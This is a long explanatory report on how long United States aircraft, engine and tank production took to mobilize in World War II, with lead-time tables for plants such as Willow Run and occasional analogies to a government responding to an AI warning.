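# How long United States industrial mobilization took in World War II, and what it suggests about responding to an AI warning

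## What did the United States try to build after 1940, and when does the clock start?

Industrial mobilization means turning a country's factories, materials and workers over to war production. The United States did this between 1940 and 1945, and at the peak its munitions output nearly equalled that of all its allies and enemies combined, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). The government hesitated at first. Later it had almost all the money and authority it could want, but still had to wait for the factories.

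That last fact bears on how quickly decision-makers could respond to an "AI warning", meaning an incident, test result or forecast that convinces them a serious AI danger is near. Responding could mean getting more computing power, more trained staff, and safeguards such as better security, testing and monitoring. Nobody has tried to do this after such a warning, but the wartime record shows how long large industrial projects took when a country badly wanted them finished, and which delays could be shortened with money and authority.

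### From the fall of France to the production peak

The United States started from a weak position. In 1939 its Army had fewer than 200,000 men, and troops on manoeuvres in that year and the next used broomsticks in place of rifles and trucks in place of tanks. American factories built 2,141 military aircraft in 1939, while Germany built 8,295, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Air Corps, then the Army's air arm, had adopted a programme for 5,500 aircraft in the spring of 1939. The United States took no further decisive step to rearm in the eight months after Germany invaded Poland that September, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the same history. As late as April 1940 the House of Representatives seemed ready to cut the War Department's request for funds by 9.5 per cent.

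The German attack on France and the Low Countries in May 1940 changed the mood within days. In *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress, May 16, 1940*, Roosevelt (1940) asked for the capacity to build at least 50,000 aircraft a year and for a programme that would provide the Army and Navy with 50,000 aircraft. Even the official history tends to treat these requests as one, but the first is for a yearly rate and the second is for a total, which a country could reach without ever reaching the rate.

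Either was a startling request. Fifty thousand was roughly the number of aircraft the country had built since the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and no responsible officer in the War Department had suggested such a figure. The services split the total more or less arbitrarily, with 36,500 for the Army and 13,500 for the Navy. William Knudsen, the General Motors executive whom Roosevelt brought in to advise on production, warned that building 50,000 aircraft would take two and a half years.

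He was not far off. If one counts military aircraft from July 1940, and interpolates between the official production rates for December 1941 and December 1942, the fifty-thousandth came out around the end of August 1942, some 27 months after Roosevelt's speech. The yearly rate passed 50,000 a month or so earlier. (This is a straight-line estimate and could easily be wrong by a few weeks.)

Meanwhile Britain was buying American aircraft in large numbers, and by the end of 1940 it was running out of means to pay. The Lend-Lease Act of 11 March 1941 let the President transfer arms to countries whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. At the end of March, ten months after the call for 50,000 aircraft, the Air Corps' striking force had 543 combat aircraft, of which only 38 were first-line and fit for combat. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* explains that this was partly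 deliberate, because Britain had a high priority on late models and the Air Corps needed trainers before it could use many bombers.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and Germany declared war four days later. On 6 January 1942, Roosevelt's *State of the Union Address* (1942) raised the goals to 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. He also wanted 45,000 tanks in 1942 and 75,000 in 1943, and for merchant shipbuilding to rise from 1.1 million tons in 1941 to 6 million in 1942 and 10 million in 1943. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the war administration, recounts that Hanson Baldwin, the military expert of the *New York Times*, thought the country might double its aircraft output in a year but would hardly triple it. Aircraft output went up about two and a half times.

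Factories built 47,836 aircraft in 1942 and 85,898 in 1943, missing the goals for both years. They missed the combat aircraft goals by more. Roosevelt had asked for 45,000 in 1942 and 100,000 in 1943, but the services accepted 24,864 and 54,077.

Total munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944. Aircraft production peaked in March 1944, when factories made 9,113 planes. The services then cut their requirements and production declined, so the peak may not have been the most the factories could make.

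### Who ran it

Roosevelt gradually set up agencies to manage mobilization, but they gained real authority only late. The National Defense Advisory Commission, which he revived on 28 May 1940, had seven advisers, including Knudsen, who each reported directly to him. It had no chairman and no power to make decisions. The Office of Production Management followed in January 1941 under Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman. It was meant to increase and regulate defence production, and it could make metal producers fill defence orders first, but Gropman stresses that it never controlled civilian production.

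The War Production Board replaced it in January 1942. One man, Donald Nelson, now held the President's powers over industry, raw materials, priorities and rationing, though he chose to let the Army and Navy keep placing contracts. Disputes between his board and other powerful agencies still went to Roosevelt until May 1943, when the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes took over settling them. Byrnes's authority also covered manpower, and people called him the "assistant president", as Schubert notes in a survey for the US Army Center of Military History.

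The Defense Plant Corporation, part of a government lender called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, built factories at public expense and leased them to private firms. Manufacturers had worried that the emergency would end and leave them owning expensive empty buildings, and leasing shifted that risk to the government. The government put up 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, most of it through this corporation, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in The Army Air Forces in World War II.

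### Four clocks for one bomber plant

A lead time runs from a starting event to a result, and a figure for it is of little use unless the reader knows both. The starting event might be a decision, a contract or the start of construction. The result might be one finished aircraft or full production. It helps to split the lead time into two parts. *Time to first unit* runs from the starting event to the plant's delivery of its first acceptable product. *Ramp-up* runs from that delivery to the *peak rate*, the highest monthly output the plant sustained.

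Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made the four-engined B-24 bomber, shows how much the measured time depends on the starting event. According to a *Chronology* of the plant and its surroundings, the Air Corps issued letters of intent to Ford on 21 February 1941, and Ford broke ground on 18 April. The first bomber appeared on 10 September 1942. Production peaked in March 1944, when the plant completed a B-24 every 63 minutes.

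| Clock starts at | Months to first bomber | Months to peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt's call, 16 May 1940 | 28 | 46 |
| Letters of intent, 21 February 1941 | 19 | 37 |
| Ground-breaking, 18 April 1941 | 17 | 35 |
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | 9 | 27 |

(The months are rounded, and the peak counts as mid-March 1944. A letter of intent comes before the formal contract, so a strict contract clock would start somewhat later. The date of the first bomber is the date of production, and the Army may have accepted it later.)

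It is therefore true both that Willow Run took nine months to produce a bomber and that it took almost four years to reach its peak. The nine-month figure is more misleading, because it counts from Pearl Harbor, when Ford had already been building for more than seven months. The 46-month figure starts too early, because nobody had ordered this plant for the first nine months, and the plan for a pool of B-24 makers that included Ford only took shape towards the end of 1940.

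If the question is how fast a company can build a bomber plant and get it running, the clock should start at the contract or the ground-breaking. It should start in May 1940, and include the hesitation that followed, if the question is how long a country waits for weapons after its leaders first become alarmed. A government that had just received an AI warning would face the second question.

Willow Run illustrates the clocks well, but it is not typical, because Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and its order grew along the way. Ford was originally supposed to make 100 sets of parts a month for other firms to assemble, but in 1941 the government enlarged the plan to 150 sets plus 200 complete bombers. New assembly plants took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, according to The Army Air Forces in World War II.

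### Counting the aircraft

*The Production Record* has the following yearly totals. The weights cover airframes (roughly, the aircraft without its engines) and include spare parts.

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight, million pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | not given |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 24.6 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90.5 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 314.8 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 758.8 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101.1 |

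Other counts differ, mostly because they cover different aircraft or months. The United States also built 6,785 civil aircraft in 1940 and 6,844 in 1941, so counting all aircraft roughly doubles the 1940 figure and adds about a third to the 1941 figure. By 1942 civil production had fallen to 985, so including it makes little difference. Some wartime tables start in July 1940 and so show only 3,807 aircraft for that year. The military totals leave out nearly 16,000 gliders but include some target aircraft and a few thousand aircraft that Canadian plants built for the United States. The official history gives 6,028 for 1940 in one table and 6,086 in another, a difference too small to matter here.

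The choice between number and weight matters much more. Between 1940 and 1944 the number of military aircraft rose about 16-fold and their weight about 45-fold. Weight rose faster because the services moved from trainers and light aircraft towards heavy bombers. In 1941 nearly half of all the aircraft they accepted were trainers. From 1943 to 1944 the weight rose by 45 per cent but the number by only 12 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the industry was levelling off. Weight is the better measure of how much work the factories did, but the number is still useful because Roosevelt set his goals in numbers of aircraft.

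### Two periods, two degrees of urgency

Pearl Harbor came almost nineteen months after the call for 50,000 aircraft, and throughout that time the United States mobilized with only partial urgency. Schubert puts appropriations at over $8 billion in 1940 and $26 billion in 1941, more than the Army could absorb, but full-scale mobilization was still politically impossible. A dispute over profits and taxes held up aircraft contracts through the summer of 1940, and the car companies were reluctant to give up their best business since 1929. At the time of the attack, about 15 per cent of industrial production was going to the war effort, and at the end of 1941 five million Americans were still out of work. None of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorized after June 1940 had yet produced an aircraft.

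After the attack, the Army Air Forces put plant construction on a 24-hour schedule and paid the extra cost. The War Production Board stopped passenger car production after 31 January 1942. Urgency was now near its maximum, but in May 1942 Lockheed, Boeing and North American were still running some of their plants only five days a week.

Military aircraft output grew by 222 per cent in 1941, 146 per cent in 1942 and 80 per cent in 1943. The fastest proportional growth came in 1941, when mobilization was still half-hearted, so the yearly totals don't support crediting the rise in output to urgency after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December. Growth was faster in 1941 partly because output started from a small base. Lead times also mattered, since older plants did most of the production through the first year of the war, and much of their expansion was complete before the attack.

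A lead time that spans December 1941 therefore mixes two different situations, so it is safer to look at periods that fall entirely before or after that month. At Willow Run, for example, production took eighteen months to climb from the first bomber in September 1942 to its peak in March 1944. The government had paid for the plant, and the Army Air Forces ranked heavy bombers above every other programme. Washington's hesitation before the war can't account for much of those eighteen months.

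## How long did new aircraft plants take to reach full production?

A new assembly plant took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, with 18 months from the start of construction to the first aircraft the Army would accept and another 13 months of ramp-up. The slowest plants took up to three and a half years. The Army Air Forces in World War II gives these figures, which it took from an earlier Army Air Forces study of industrial expansion.

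| Job | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assembly plant | Start of construction | First acceptable aircraft | 18 |
| New assembly plant | Start of construction | Full operation | 31 |
| New engine plant | Start of construction | Full operation | 23 |
| Expanding a working plant | Start of the expansion | Revised schedule met | 21 |
| Switching a plant to another type | Start of the change | Full production of the new type | 28 |

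The history doesn't define "full operation." The term most likely means that a plant was meeting the Army's monthly schedule for it, which was not necessarily the highest rate the plant ever reached.

Expanding a working plant was ten months faster than building a new one, presumably because the company already had managers, trained workers and a design in production on the site. An extension is also a smaller job than a new factory, which may account for some of the ten months.

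During the 28 months it took to change types of aircraft, a plant usually kept making the old type in falling numbers, so it lost much less than 28 months of output. An air force that needed the new type still had to wait the full 28 months.

The average engine plant was in full operation only five months after the average assembly plant delivered its first aircraft. This surprised the experts, who had expected assembly plants to be quicker.

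In October 1940 the Air Corps thought a new assembly plant might take as much as twenty months to build. The first aircraft came slightly sooner than that, but full production took almost a year longer than the estimate.

### Why the new plants had built nothing by Pearl Harbor

According to the official history, none of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government authorized after June 1940 had produced an aircraft by 7 December 1941. None of them reached full production before 1943. The finding excludes extensions to existing factories, which carried production through 1942.

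The contract dates explain most of this. General Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, recommended new government bomber plants in early September 1940, and Roosevelt approved two of them on 16 November. In December the planners worked out that two plants could not assemble as many bombers as they wanted, so they planned four, at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City and Fort Worth. The companies did not sign construction contracts until February and March 1941.

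Those contracts were nine or ten months old when Japan attacked. Adding the average lead times to the contract dates gives August or September 1942 for the first aircraft and September or October 1943 for full operation. The right dates would be slightly later, because the averages are measured from the start of construction. In December 1942 Arnold told his staff that all four plants were running at 20 per cent of capacity or less, and they did not reach full operation until late 1943. They took about as long as the average plant, and it was normal for plants of their age to be producing nothing in December 1941.

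After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government contracted for six more large assembly plants: two for the B-29 bomber, one for the B-24 and three for transport aircraft. A plant that broke ground in January 1942 and took the average time at each stage would have delivered its first aircraft in July 1943 and reached full operation in August 1944. A typical plant from this group would therefore still have been ramping up when national aircraft output peaked in March 1944.

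Extra urgency may have made these later plants faster than the earlier ones. The official history gives no separate average for them, so its averages alone can't show whether they were faster.

### Floor space grew faster than the plants could use it

The official history also gives the industry's floor space, here in millions of square feet. The totals from 1943 on include a small amount for gliders.

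| Date | Airframes | Engines | Propellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1940 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| January 1941 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 25.5 |
| January 1943 | 77.5 | 31.8 | 5.2 | 117.1 |
| December 1943 | 110.4 | 54.2 | 6.8 | 175.0 |
| December 1944 | 103.0 | 54.9 | 7.9 | 167.4 |

Total space grew about 13-fold in the four years to December 1943. Airframe space grew between 11 and 12 times and engine space 18 times. One engine plant, which Chrysler's Dodge division ran in Chicago, had as much floor space as the whole American engine industry had had at the start of 1941. (*The Production Record* has lower estimates, of eight or nine times for the main contractors and perhaps twelve times if one adds their subcontractors.)

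By the end of 1942 it was clear that the industry would eventually have enough plant to meet its goals, but production was still well below them. The four inland bomber plants show why. Their buildings were up, but the companies had only just started making aircraft in them. Deliveries usually ran behind schedule in these years, and the official history attributes the delays in reaching full production to poor management and shortages of materials and labour, not to a lack of factories.

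The figures for 1944 support this. Airframe makers had about 14 per cent more space in 1944 than in 1943 (averaging the space at the start and end of each year), but they produced 45 per cent more aircraft by weight. Also, only 35 per cent of the money spent on plants under Army Air Forces supervision went on constructing and altering buildings, while 61 per cent went on machinery and equipment.

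Britain seems to have had a similar experience. Mensforth (2019), in *Airframe Production*, writes that floor space and equipment were adequate throughout the war, and that labour was the first limit on output and raw materials the next. A finished building was therefore a poor sign that a plant would soon produce aircraft in large numbers.

### Willow Run, date by date

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run is the best-documented case of a long ramp-up. According to an account from the Ann Arbor District Library, Ford received a first contract, for $3.4 million of B-24 subassemblies, about five weeks before the ground-breaking. That puts the contract in mid-March 1941, after the letters of intent of February.

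| Date | Event | Months from ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 1941 | First contract, for subassemblies | −1 |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| September 1941 | First parts | 5 |
| 15 May 1942 | First B-24 off the line | 13 |
| 10 September 1942 | First B-24 in the production count | 17 |
| September 1943 | Army command proposes a takeover | 29 |
| March 1944 | One bomber every 63 minutes | 35 |
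| August 1944 | Official peak, 428 bombers | 40 |

Ford was quick to get the building into use. Its contractors put up the main building in sections, with plywood partitions between the finished and unfinished parts, and Ford began making components in September 1941 while construction continued around them. This comes from The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by the staff of a Michigan museum. (The museum dates the start of construction to March 1941, a month before the ground-breaking, perhaps because it counts work to clear the site.)

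Ford then needed another year to get from the first parts to a delivered bomber. A B-24 had 1,225,000 parts, and Ford needed more than 30,000 stamping dies, the heavy metal forms that press a sheet into a part, to shape them. Eight or nine changes of car model would have required as many dies. About 900 people designed the critical tooling, working day and night, seven days a week.

Swopes (2022), in *Willow Run Airplane Plant*, dates the first B-24 off the assembly line to 15 May 1942. The plant's *Chronology* dates it to September, which is also when Ford's deliveries began according to the official history. Measured to first delivery, the plant took 17 months to produce its first unit, a month less than the average for new assembly plants. Willow Run became notorious for its slowness, but Ford lost the time later, during the ramp-up.

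Ford built only 56 bombers in 1942. According to the museum, it then built 37 in January 1943, 70 in February, 96 in March and 146 in April, and output climbed steadily for the rest of the year. If the monthly figures are right, output can't have kept climbing, because History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* gives a total of 1,315 complete aircraft by the end of 1943, which leaves 910 for May to December, or about 114 a month. Either output fell after April, or the spring figures include some of the kits of parts that Ford was also making for the plants at Tulsa and Fort Worth.

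Ford averaged about 105 complete bombers a month in 1943, a quarter of its peak rate. The museum attributes much of the trouble to the government's constant design changes, which forced Ford to alter an assembly line built around a fixed design. A lack of workers can't be the whole explanation, because employment peaked at 42,506 people in June 1943, at least nine months before output peaked.

The Army Air Forces confronted Ford over missed schedules on 11 August 1943. In September its Materiel Command, which handled procurement, gave up hope that Ford would meet the schedules and seriously suggested that the government take over management of the plant. The War Department chose instead to put heavy pressure on the company. According to the official history, the pressure helped. It may have, but most of the tooling and staff were in place by then, so output would probably have risen anyway.

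### Which peak?

Accounts of Willow Run give at least four different peaks. The official history has 428 bombers in August 1944. The museum has 453 in April 1944, which Ford built in 468 working hours, with two nine-hour shifts a day and six days a week. That is roughly one bomber an hour, and it is the source of the famous figure of 63 minutes, which therefore leaves out the hours when the plant was shut. Both the *Chronology* and The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* date the 63-minute pace to March. A photograph caption in Air Force Magazine (2013) mentions 500 a month at some unstated point. (A rate of 650 a month also turns up, but this was only a plan, and the government cut the order before Ford could carry it out.)

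The official figure and the museum's must count different things, because otherwise April would be the peak month. The most likely explanation is that one of them includes kits. Ford celebrated its 6,000th B-24 in September 1944, and the museum says another 2,685 followed, for a total of 8,685. But Ford built only about 6,790 complete bombers. The remaining 1,893 were kits, so Ford must have included kits in its milestones, and it may have included them in its monthly record too. Ford may also have counted bombers when they left the line, while the Army counted them when it accepted them. The figure of 500 could include kits or could just be rounded up.

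The safest figure for complete aircraft is 428. Ford was already working at close to its best rate in March or April, some 35 months after the ground-breaking. The ramp-up was more or less over by then, so the exact date of the peak matters less than it seems to. Measured to August, the highest single month, the plant took 40 months.

### The shape of a ramp-up

Willow Run's ramp-up lasted 18 months if measured to March 1944 and 23 months if measured to August. For comparison, Stanley (1949), in the British study *The time to achieve peak output with special reference to aircraft production*, used data from several countries and found that factories usually took 12 to 18 months to go from the first delivery of a new type to their planned peak rate. The American average of 13 months is near the fast end of this range.

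Stanley also found that output grew along a common curve, the logistic, which is shaped like a stretched S. Output rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. Atkinson and Harris (1963), in *Statistical Parameters in Planning Aero-Engine Production*, write the curve as

$$Y = \frac{k}{1 + 10^{\,a + bX}}$$

where *Y* is the output in month *X*, and the month of the first delivery is month 1. The constant *k* is the ceiling, which output approaches but never quite reaches. The constant *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later. The constant *b* is negative and sets the steepness.

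Stanley measured the pace of a ramp-up by *B* = −1/*b*. *B* is the number of months it takes for the ratio of the output a factory still lacks to the output it already has to fall to a tenth of its value. A smaller *B* means a faster ramp-up.

Suppose a factory's planned peak is 100 aircraft a month. Atkinson and Harris suggest average values of *k* = 104, *a* = 1.40 and *b* = −0.155. (Their report prints 1.55 instead of 0.155, but only 0.155 gives their stated rate of 100 in month 18.) These values come from nine types and production runs of British military jet engines in the early 1950s, so the example shows the shape of a typical ramp-up and is not a fit to wartime aircraft. In month 6 the exponent is 1.40 − 0.155 × 6 = 0.47. Ten to the power 0.47 is 2.95, so the production rate is 104 / (1 + 2.95), or about 26 aircraft a month.

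| Month from first delivery | Aircraft that month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 24 |
| 6 | 26 | 85 |
| 9 | 52 | 213 |
| 12 | 77 | 421 |
| 15 | 93 | 687 |
| 18 | 100 | 981 |

In its first six months the factory delivers 85 aircraft, fewer than it later delivers in a single month. Over the full 18 months it delivers a little over half of what it would have made by running at the peak rate from the start. The first delivery is therefore a weak signal of full production. Someone who saw the plant in month 5, when it was making 20 aircraft a month, might well think the project had failed. Arnold found the four inland bomber plants in roughly this state in December 1942.

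Willow Run fell far behind the example curve in 1943. If September 1942 is month 1, then 1943 covers months 5 to 16, when a factory on the curve would have averaged 62 per cent of its peak rate. With a peak of 428 bombers a month, Willow Run would have averaged about 265 a month, but Ford averaged 105.

Stanley could not explain fast and slow ramp-ups by simple physical conditions such as the size of the aircraft or of the programme. He thought the causes were mostly "intangible". Atkinson and Harris similarly found that neither the size of the engine nor the scale of output made a significant difference in engine production, and that results varied more between factories than within them. Their sample was small, with nine series from seven factories, but these findings are consistent with *The Production Record*, which describes an acute shortage of managers and engineers. The five leading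 airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 each five years later.

The official history reports that fighter plants got into production more quickly than bomber plants. Bomber plants could have taken longer to deliver their first aircraft and still ramped up at much the same pace afterwards.

Atkinson and Harris's engines also suggest that urgency did not drastically shorten ramp-ups. Their ramp-ups generally took 15 to 21 months, most often 18, in the early 1950s, when factories were under far less pressure than in 1943. The wartime ramp-ups were only somewhat shorter, at 12 to 18 months. The comparison is rough, because jet engines differ from wartime airframes and the firms were different too.

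The logistic curve has limits as a forecasting tool. It has three adjustable constants, so it will fit almost any S-shaped series after the event. In three of the nine engine series it fitted only part of the data, which Atkinson and Harris attributed to changes in the production programme. Early in a ramp-up, when a forecast would be most useful, there are too few months of data to estimate the curve reliably.

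### What the averages hide

Twelve large pre-war plants, with big extensions, built more than half of all airframe weight between 1940 and 1944, while new assembly plants built a little over 35 per cent. The official history's main source on this point is *Problems of accelerating aircraft production during World War II* (Lilley and others, 1946). The country relied mostly on expanding existing plants, which took 21 months. New plants took 31 months and contributed mainly in the last two years.

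The new plants also differed greatly in size. Willow Run made 92.6 million pounds of airframes in 1944, more than any other plant and about a twelfth of the national total. If the official average counts each plant once, as it appears to, Willow Run's slow ramp-up counts no more than a small fighter plant's, although it deprived the Army of far more aircraft.

Some plants never reached full operation. Higgins Aircraft's factory in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced two C-46 transports before the war ended. General Motors' Fisher Body division was supposed to assemble B-29s in Cleveland but made only parts and subassemblies for them. Such plants have no lead time to include in an average, so the 31-month average probably covers only the plants that did reach full operation.

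Production targets often changed while plants were being built. In 1941 the government raised the planned output of Tulsa and Fort Worth from 50 bombers a month each to 75, and it enlarged Willow Run far more. Some of the time these plants took to reach full operation was therefore spent on a larger project than the one the companies had started.

The plants also depended on one another. Tulsa and Fort Worth were to assemble B-24 bombers from kits made at Ford's Willow Run plant. When Willow Run fell behind, Consolidated, which had designed the B-24, had to send kits from San Diego to keep them going. A delay at one plant could therefore delay others, but the average counts each delay as if it were separate.

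The averages also mix peacetime and wartime urgency. Most of the new plants reached full operation in 1943. At the average lead time of 31 months, even a plant that reached it in December would have started in about May 1941. So most of these plants probably broke ground in peacetime and finished under wartime pressure.

Finally, these times are measured from a design that already existed. The Air Corps had agreed to let Britain and France buy the B-24 in March 1940, more than a year before Ford broke ground on its plant. A new aircraft took much longer. In the early 1950s the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, estimated that a jet fighter then being designed would need a year to reach a full-size mock-up and two years to reach experimental models. It expected the Air Force to accept the first production aircraft after 48 months, and output to start increasing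 only then.

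## How long did it take to turn car factories into arms factories?

The car industry finished most of its conversion about five months after it stopped making passenger cars at the end of January 1942. By June, about 66 per cent of its machine tools were on war work, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Those machines were not necessarily making weapons at their full rate, so the five months cannot be compared directly with the 31 months an average new aircraft plant took to reach full operation. A car-engine factory that switched to aircraft engines took about 23 months to reach full production, the same as a new engine plant.

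*Conversion* means switching an existing civilian factory to military production rather than building a new plant. The company first clears its car lines. It can then move and reset its general-purpose *machine tools*, the powered machines such as lathes, mills and grinders that cut and shape metal, but it may have to replace a machine that can only bore one model of engine block. It also needs new *tooling*, the jigs, dies and fixtures made for one specific design. Finally, it has to retrain its workers and supervisors. Some of these steps can overlap, but full production can't begin until the last essential machine is in place.

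The time saved by conversion therefore depended on how much of the old equipment suited the new product.

### Trucks and aircraft engines

Car companies could make army trucks with little or no conversion. The car industry delivered $142 million of war products in 1940, and more than 70 per cent of that was vehicles and vehicle parts. In 1941 it delivered $933 million, of which vehicles and parts made up more than 56 per cent. Its other war products that year were worth at most about $410 million, or 11 per cent of the value of its ordinary cars and trucks.

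Aircraft engines were much harder. A Ford V8 of the 1930s gave about 85 horsepower and weighed nearly seven pounds for each of them. Aircraft engines gave 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower at one or two pounds each, so their makers had to machine the parts far more finely. When Ford prepared to build engines designed by Pratt & Whitney, it found that its existing tools met only a tenth of its needs. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, a study of the car industry's conversion, writes that Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools for aircraft engines. (Ford put these engines in a new building, but it would have needed the same machines in an old one.)

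Converting an engine factory took as long as building one because, according to the official history, the special machinery took about as long to construct as a new plant. Suppose a new building takes ten months and its machinery takes twelve. A company that orders both on the same day can start production after twelve months. A company that already has a building must also wait twelve months, because it still needs the machinery. The machinery, not the building, is on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

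Chrysler's Dodge engine plant in Chicago, which the government authorized after Pearl Harbor, was also short of machine tools. Wanek notes that it needed more than 7,000 and had only three-quarters of them by late 1943.

Converting a factory usually took less time than building one, according to the official history, but engines were an exception. The history gives no average for other products.

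### Five hundred fighters a day

Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, wanted to start converting car factories at the end of 1940. Philip Murray, who headed the federation that the union belonged to, announced Reuther's plan on 23 December. The Auckland Star (1940) reported that the plan was to build 500 fighter planes a day, or about 150,000 a year, after six months' preparation. The companies would go on making cars as usual.

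The plan depended on idle capacity. Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, told radio listeners that the car industry used only 50 per cent of its maximum capacity over the year and could adapt the other half to aircraft. He added that its tool and die makers, the skilled machinists who make tooling, were partly idle.

His figure was reasonable as a yearly average. Murray put the unused capacity at about 4 million cars a year, and the industry sold 3.7 million in 1940, which implies that it was using 48 per cent of its capacity. But if the factories ran nearly full in one season and half empty in another, much of the spare capacity would be unavailable whenever car production picked up.

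Reuther also wanted the companies to pool their machine tools under a nine-member aviation production board, with three members each from government, management and labour. The carmakers called the plan technically unsound and disliked the idea of sharing management with a union. Aircraft makers didn't want the competition. The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) reported that defence production experts doubted the country could find enough machine tools or aluminium, and that they pointed out that the government had already allocated car plants to other defence work. Roosevelt gave the plan what Time called a "polite brush-off", and by the end of January 1941 the government had stopped considering it seriously.

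### From a 20 per cent cut to a complete halt

No carmaker wanted to convert first, because it would lose customers to any rival that kept making cars. By the start of 1941, the Air Corps and production officials had concluded that no company would convert alone, so the government paid for new plants instead. According to Wanek, in October 1941 the car companies were planning to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new government-built plants and 38 per cent in converted ones.

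Knudsen met the carmakers on 17 April 1941 and proposed that they cut passenger-car output by 20 per cent from 1 August. The three largest companies accepted 21.5 per cent, medium-sized companies accepted 15 per cent, and small ones were exempt. The Office of Production Management measured the cut against output over the previous twelve months, so the companies spent the time before August stockpiling steel and driving production to new heights. (If output first rises by a quarter, a cut of 20 per cent only brings it back to where it started.)

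The Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, a rival agency, thought this was far too little and announced a 50 per cent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. On 21 August the government and the industry agreed on a gradual reduction of 43.4 per cent over the year that began on 1 August.

These cuts were mainly meant to save materials, since the industry used 18 per cent of the country's steel and half its rubber. Knudsen hesitated to go further because there were not yet enough arms orders to employ all the workers and factories that a deeper cut would release. The Army and Navy, meanwhile, held back orders because industry seemed to lack the capacity to fill them.

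Pearl Harbor ended this deadlock. The government froze car sales on 1 January 1942, as *The Auto Industry Goes to War* recounts, and the War Production Board stopped passenger car and light truck production after 31 January. Since the halt applied to everyone, no company could gain by delaying its conversion. The industry had about $4 billion of munitions work in hand when the attack came and a cumulative $15 billion by June. Its defence work grew by 46 per cent in the two months after the halt, according to Wanek. Unemployment stayed lower than officials had feared, partly because conversion was so quick.

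Here too, the measured time depends on the starting event:

| Clock starts at | Months to two-thirds of machine tools on war work |
|---|---|
| Reuther Plan, 23 December 1940 | 18 |
| Knudsen proposes a cut, 17 April 1941 | 14 |
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | 7 |
| Halt in car production, 31 January 1942 | 5 |

(The months are rounded and run to the end of June 1942.)

The five-month figure makes the conversion look quickest because it leaves out more than a year in which the companies had taken on defence contracts, started new plants and begun to learn the work. It also leaves out the time needed to raise weapons output after conversion. In May 1942 the president of North American Aviation complained that the car industry was a "bottleneck" in aircraft parts. Aircraft-engine production did not peak until August 1944, when the car companies were building more than two-thirds of the engines,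 many of them in new plants.

### Who was right about the machine tools?

During the argument over the Reuther Plan, the carmakers said they could convert only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools to munitions. Labour leaders and the machine-tool industry put the share at about half. The carmakers eventually converted 66 per cent, and the official history concludes that they had tended to understate what they could do.

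By June 1942 the industry had also received new machine tools for war work. If the 66 per cent includes them, the share of the old tools on war work was lower. But even if every new tool was on war work, there would have to be nearly half as many new tools as old ones to bring the old tools' share down to 50 per cent, and one and a half times as many to bring it down to 15 per cent. Labour's estimate may therefore have been a little high, but the companies' was very probably much too low.

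Ford's existing tools could meet a tenth of an aircraft-engine plant's needs, while 66 per cent of the industry's tools were used for some kind of war work, including trucks, guns and ammunition. A company could use most of its lathes for munitions and still lack nine-tenths of what it needed for aircraft engines, so Ford's experience with engines does not necessarily vindicate the companies.

Airframes raised a similar problem. In a public debate with Reuther, General Motors president C. E. Wilson argued that very few of the industry's heavy presses could make wings and fuselages (*Debate; Reuther Plan*, 1942). Labour was closer to the truth about munitions in general, but the companies had a good point about aircraft, which were what Reuther proposed to build.

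The companies also had a motive to give low figures. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, later testified that they had supplied inaccurate data on how much they could convert. A Senate committee under Harry Truman noted that the companies changed their position only after the cuts had made car production impossible. Wanek adds that there is no direct evidence of deliberate deception. If a government asked computing companies after an AI warning how much of their capacity could do other work, it would have to rely on companies with just as much at stake in the answer.

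### Chrysler's tank plant

Chrysler made its tanks in a new factory on farmland north of Detroit, so this was not strictly a conversion, though the company brought engineers and managers from its car business. None of the engineers assigned to the job had seen a tank before they visited an Army arsenal to see one. Back in Detroit, they built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks. The dates come from *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001), a history of the plant.

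| Date | Event | Months from contract |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 1940 | Army and Chrysler sign the contract | 0 |
| 11 September 1940 | Ground preparation begins | 1 |
| Late January 1941 | Workers start moving in heavy machinery | 5 |
| 12 April 1941 | Pilot tank leaves the building | 8 |
| Early December 1941 | 500th tank | 16 |
| April 1942 | 2,000th tank | 20 |
| December 1942 | Record month, 907 tanks | 28 |

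When Chrysler signed the contract, a press report, *American Tanks*, said operations would begin within thirteen months. The company had a tank ready in eight. It saved time by doing as much as possible at once. Workers brought in machinery before the last wall was up, and a steam locomotive heated the factory until its power plant was finished. A team from Chrysler and the Army developed the pilot tank while other engineers planned a layout with more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures.

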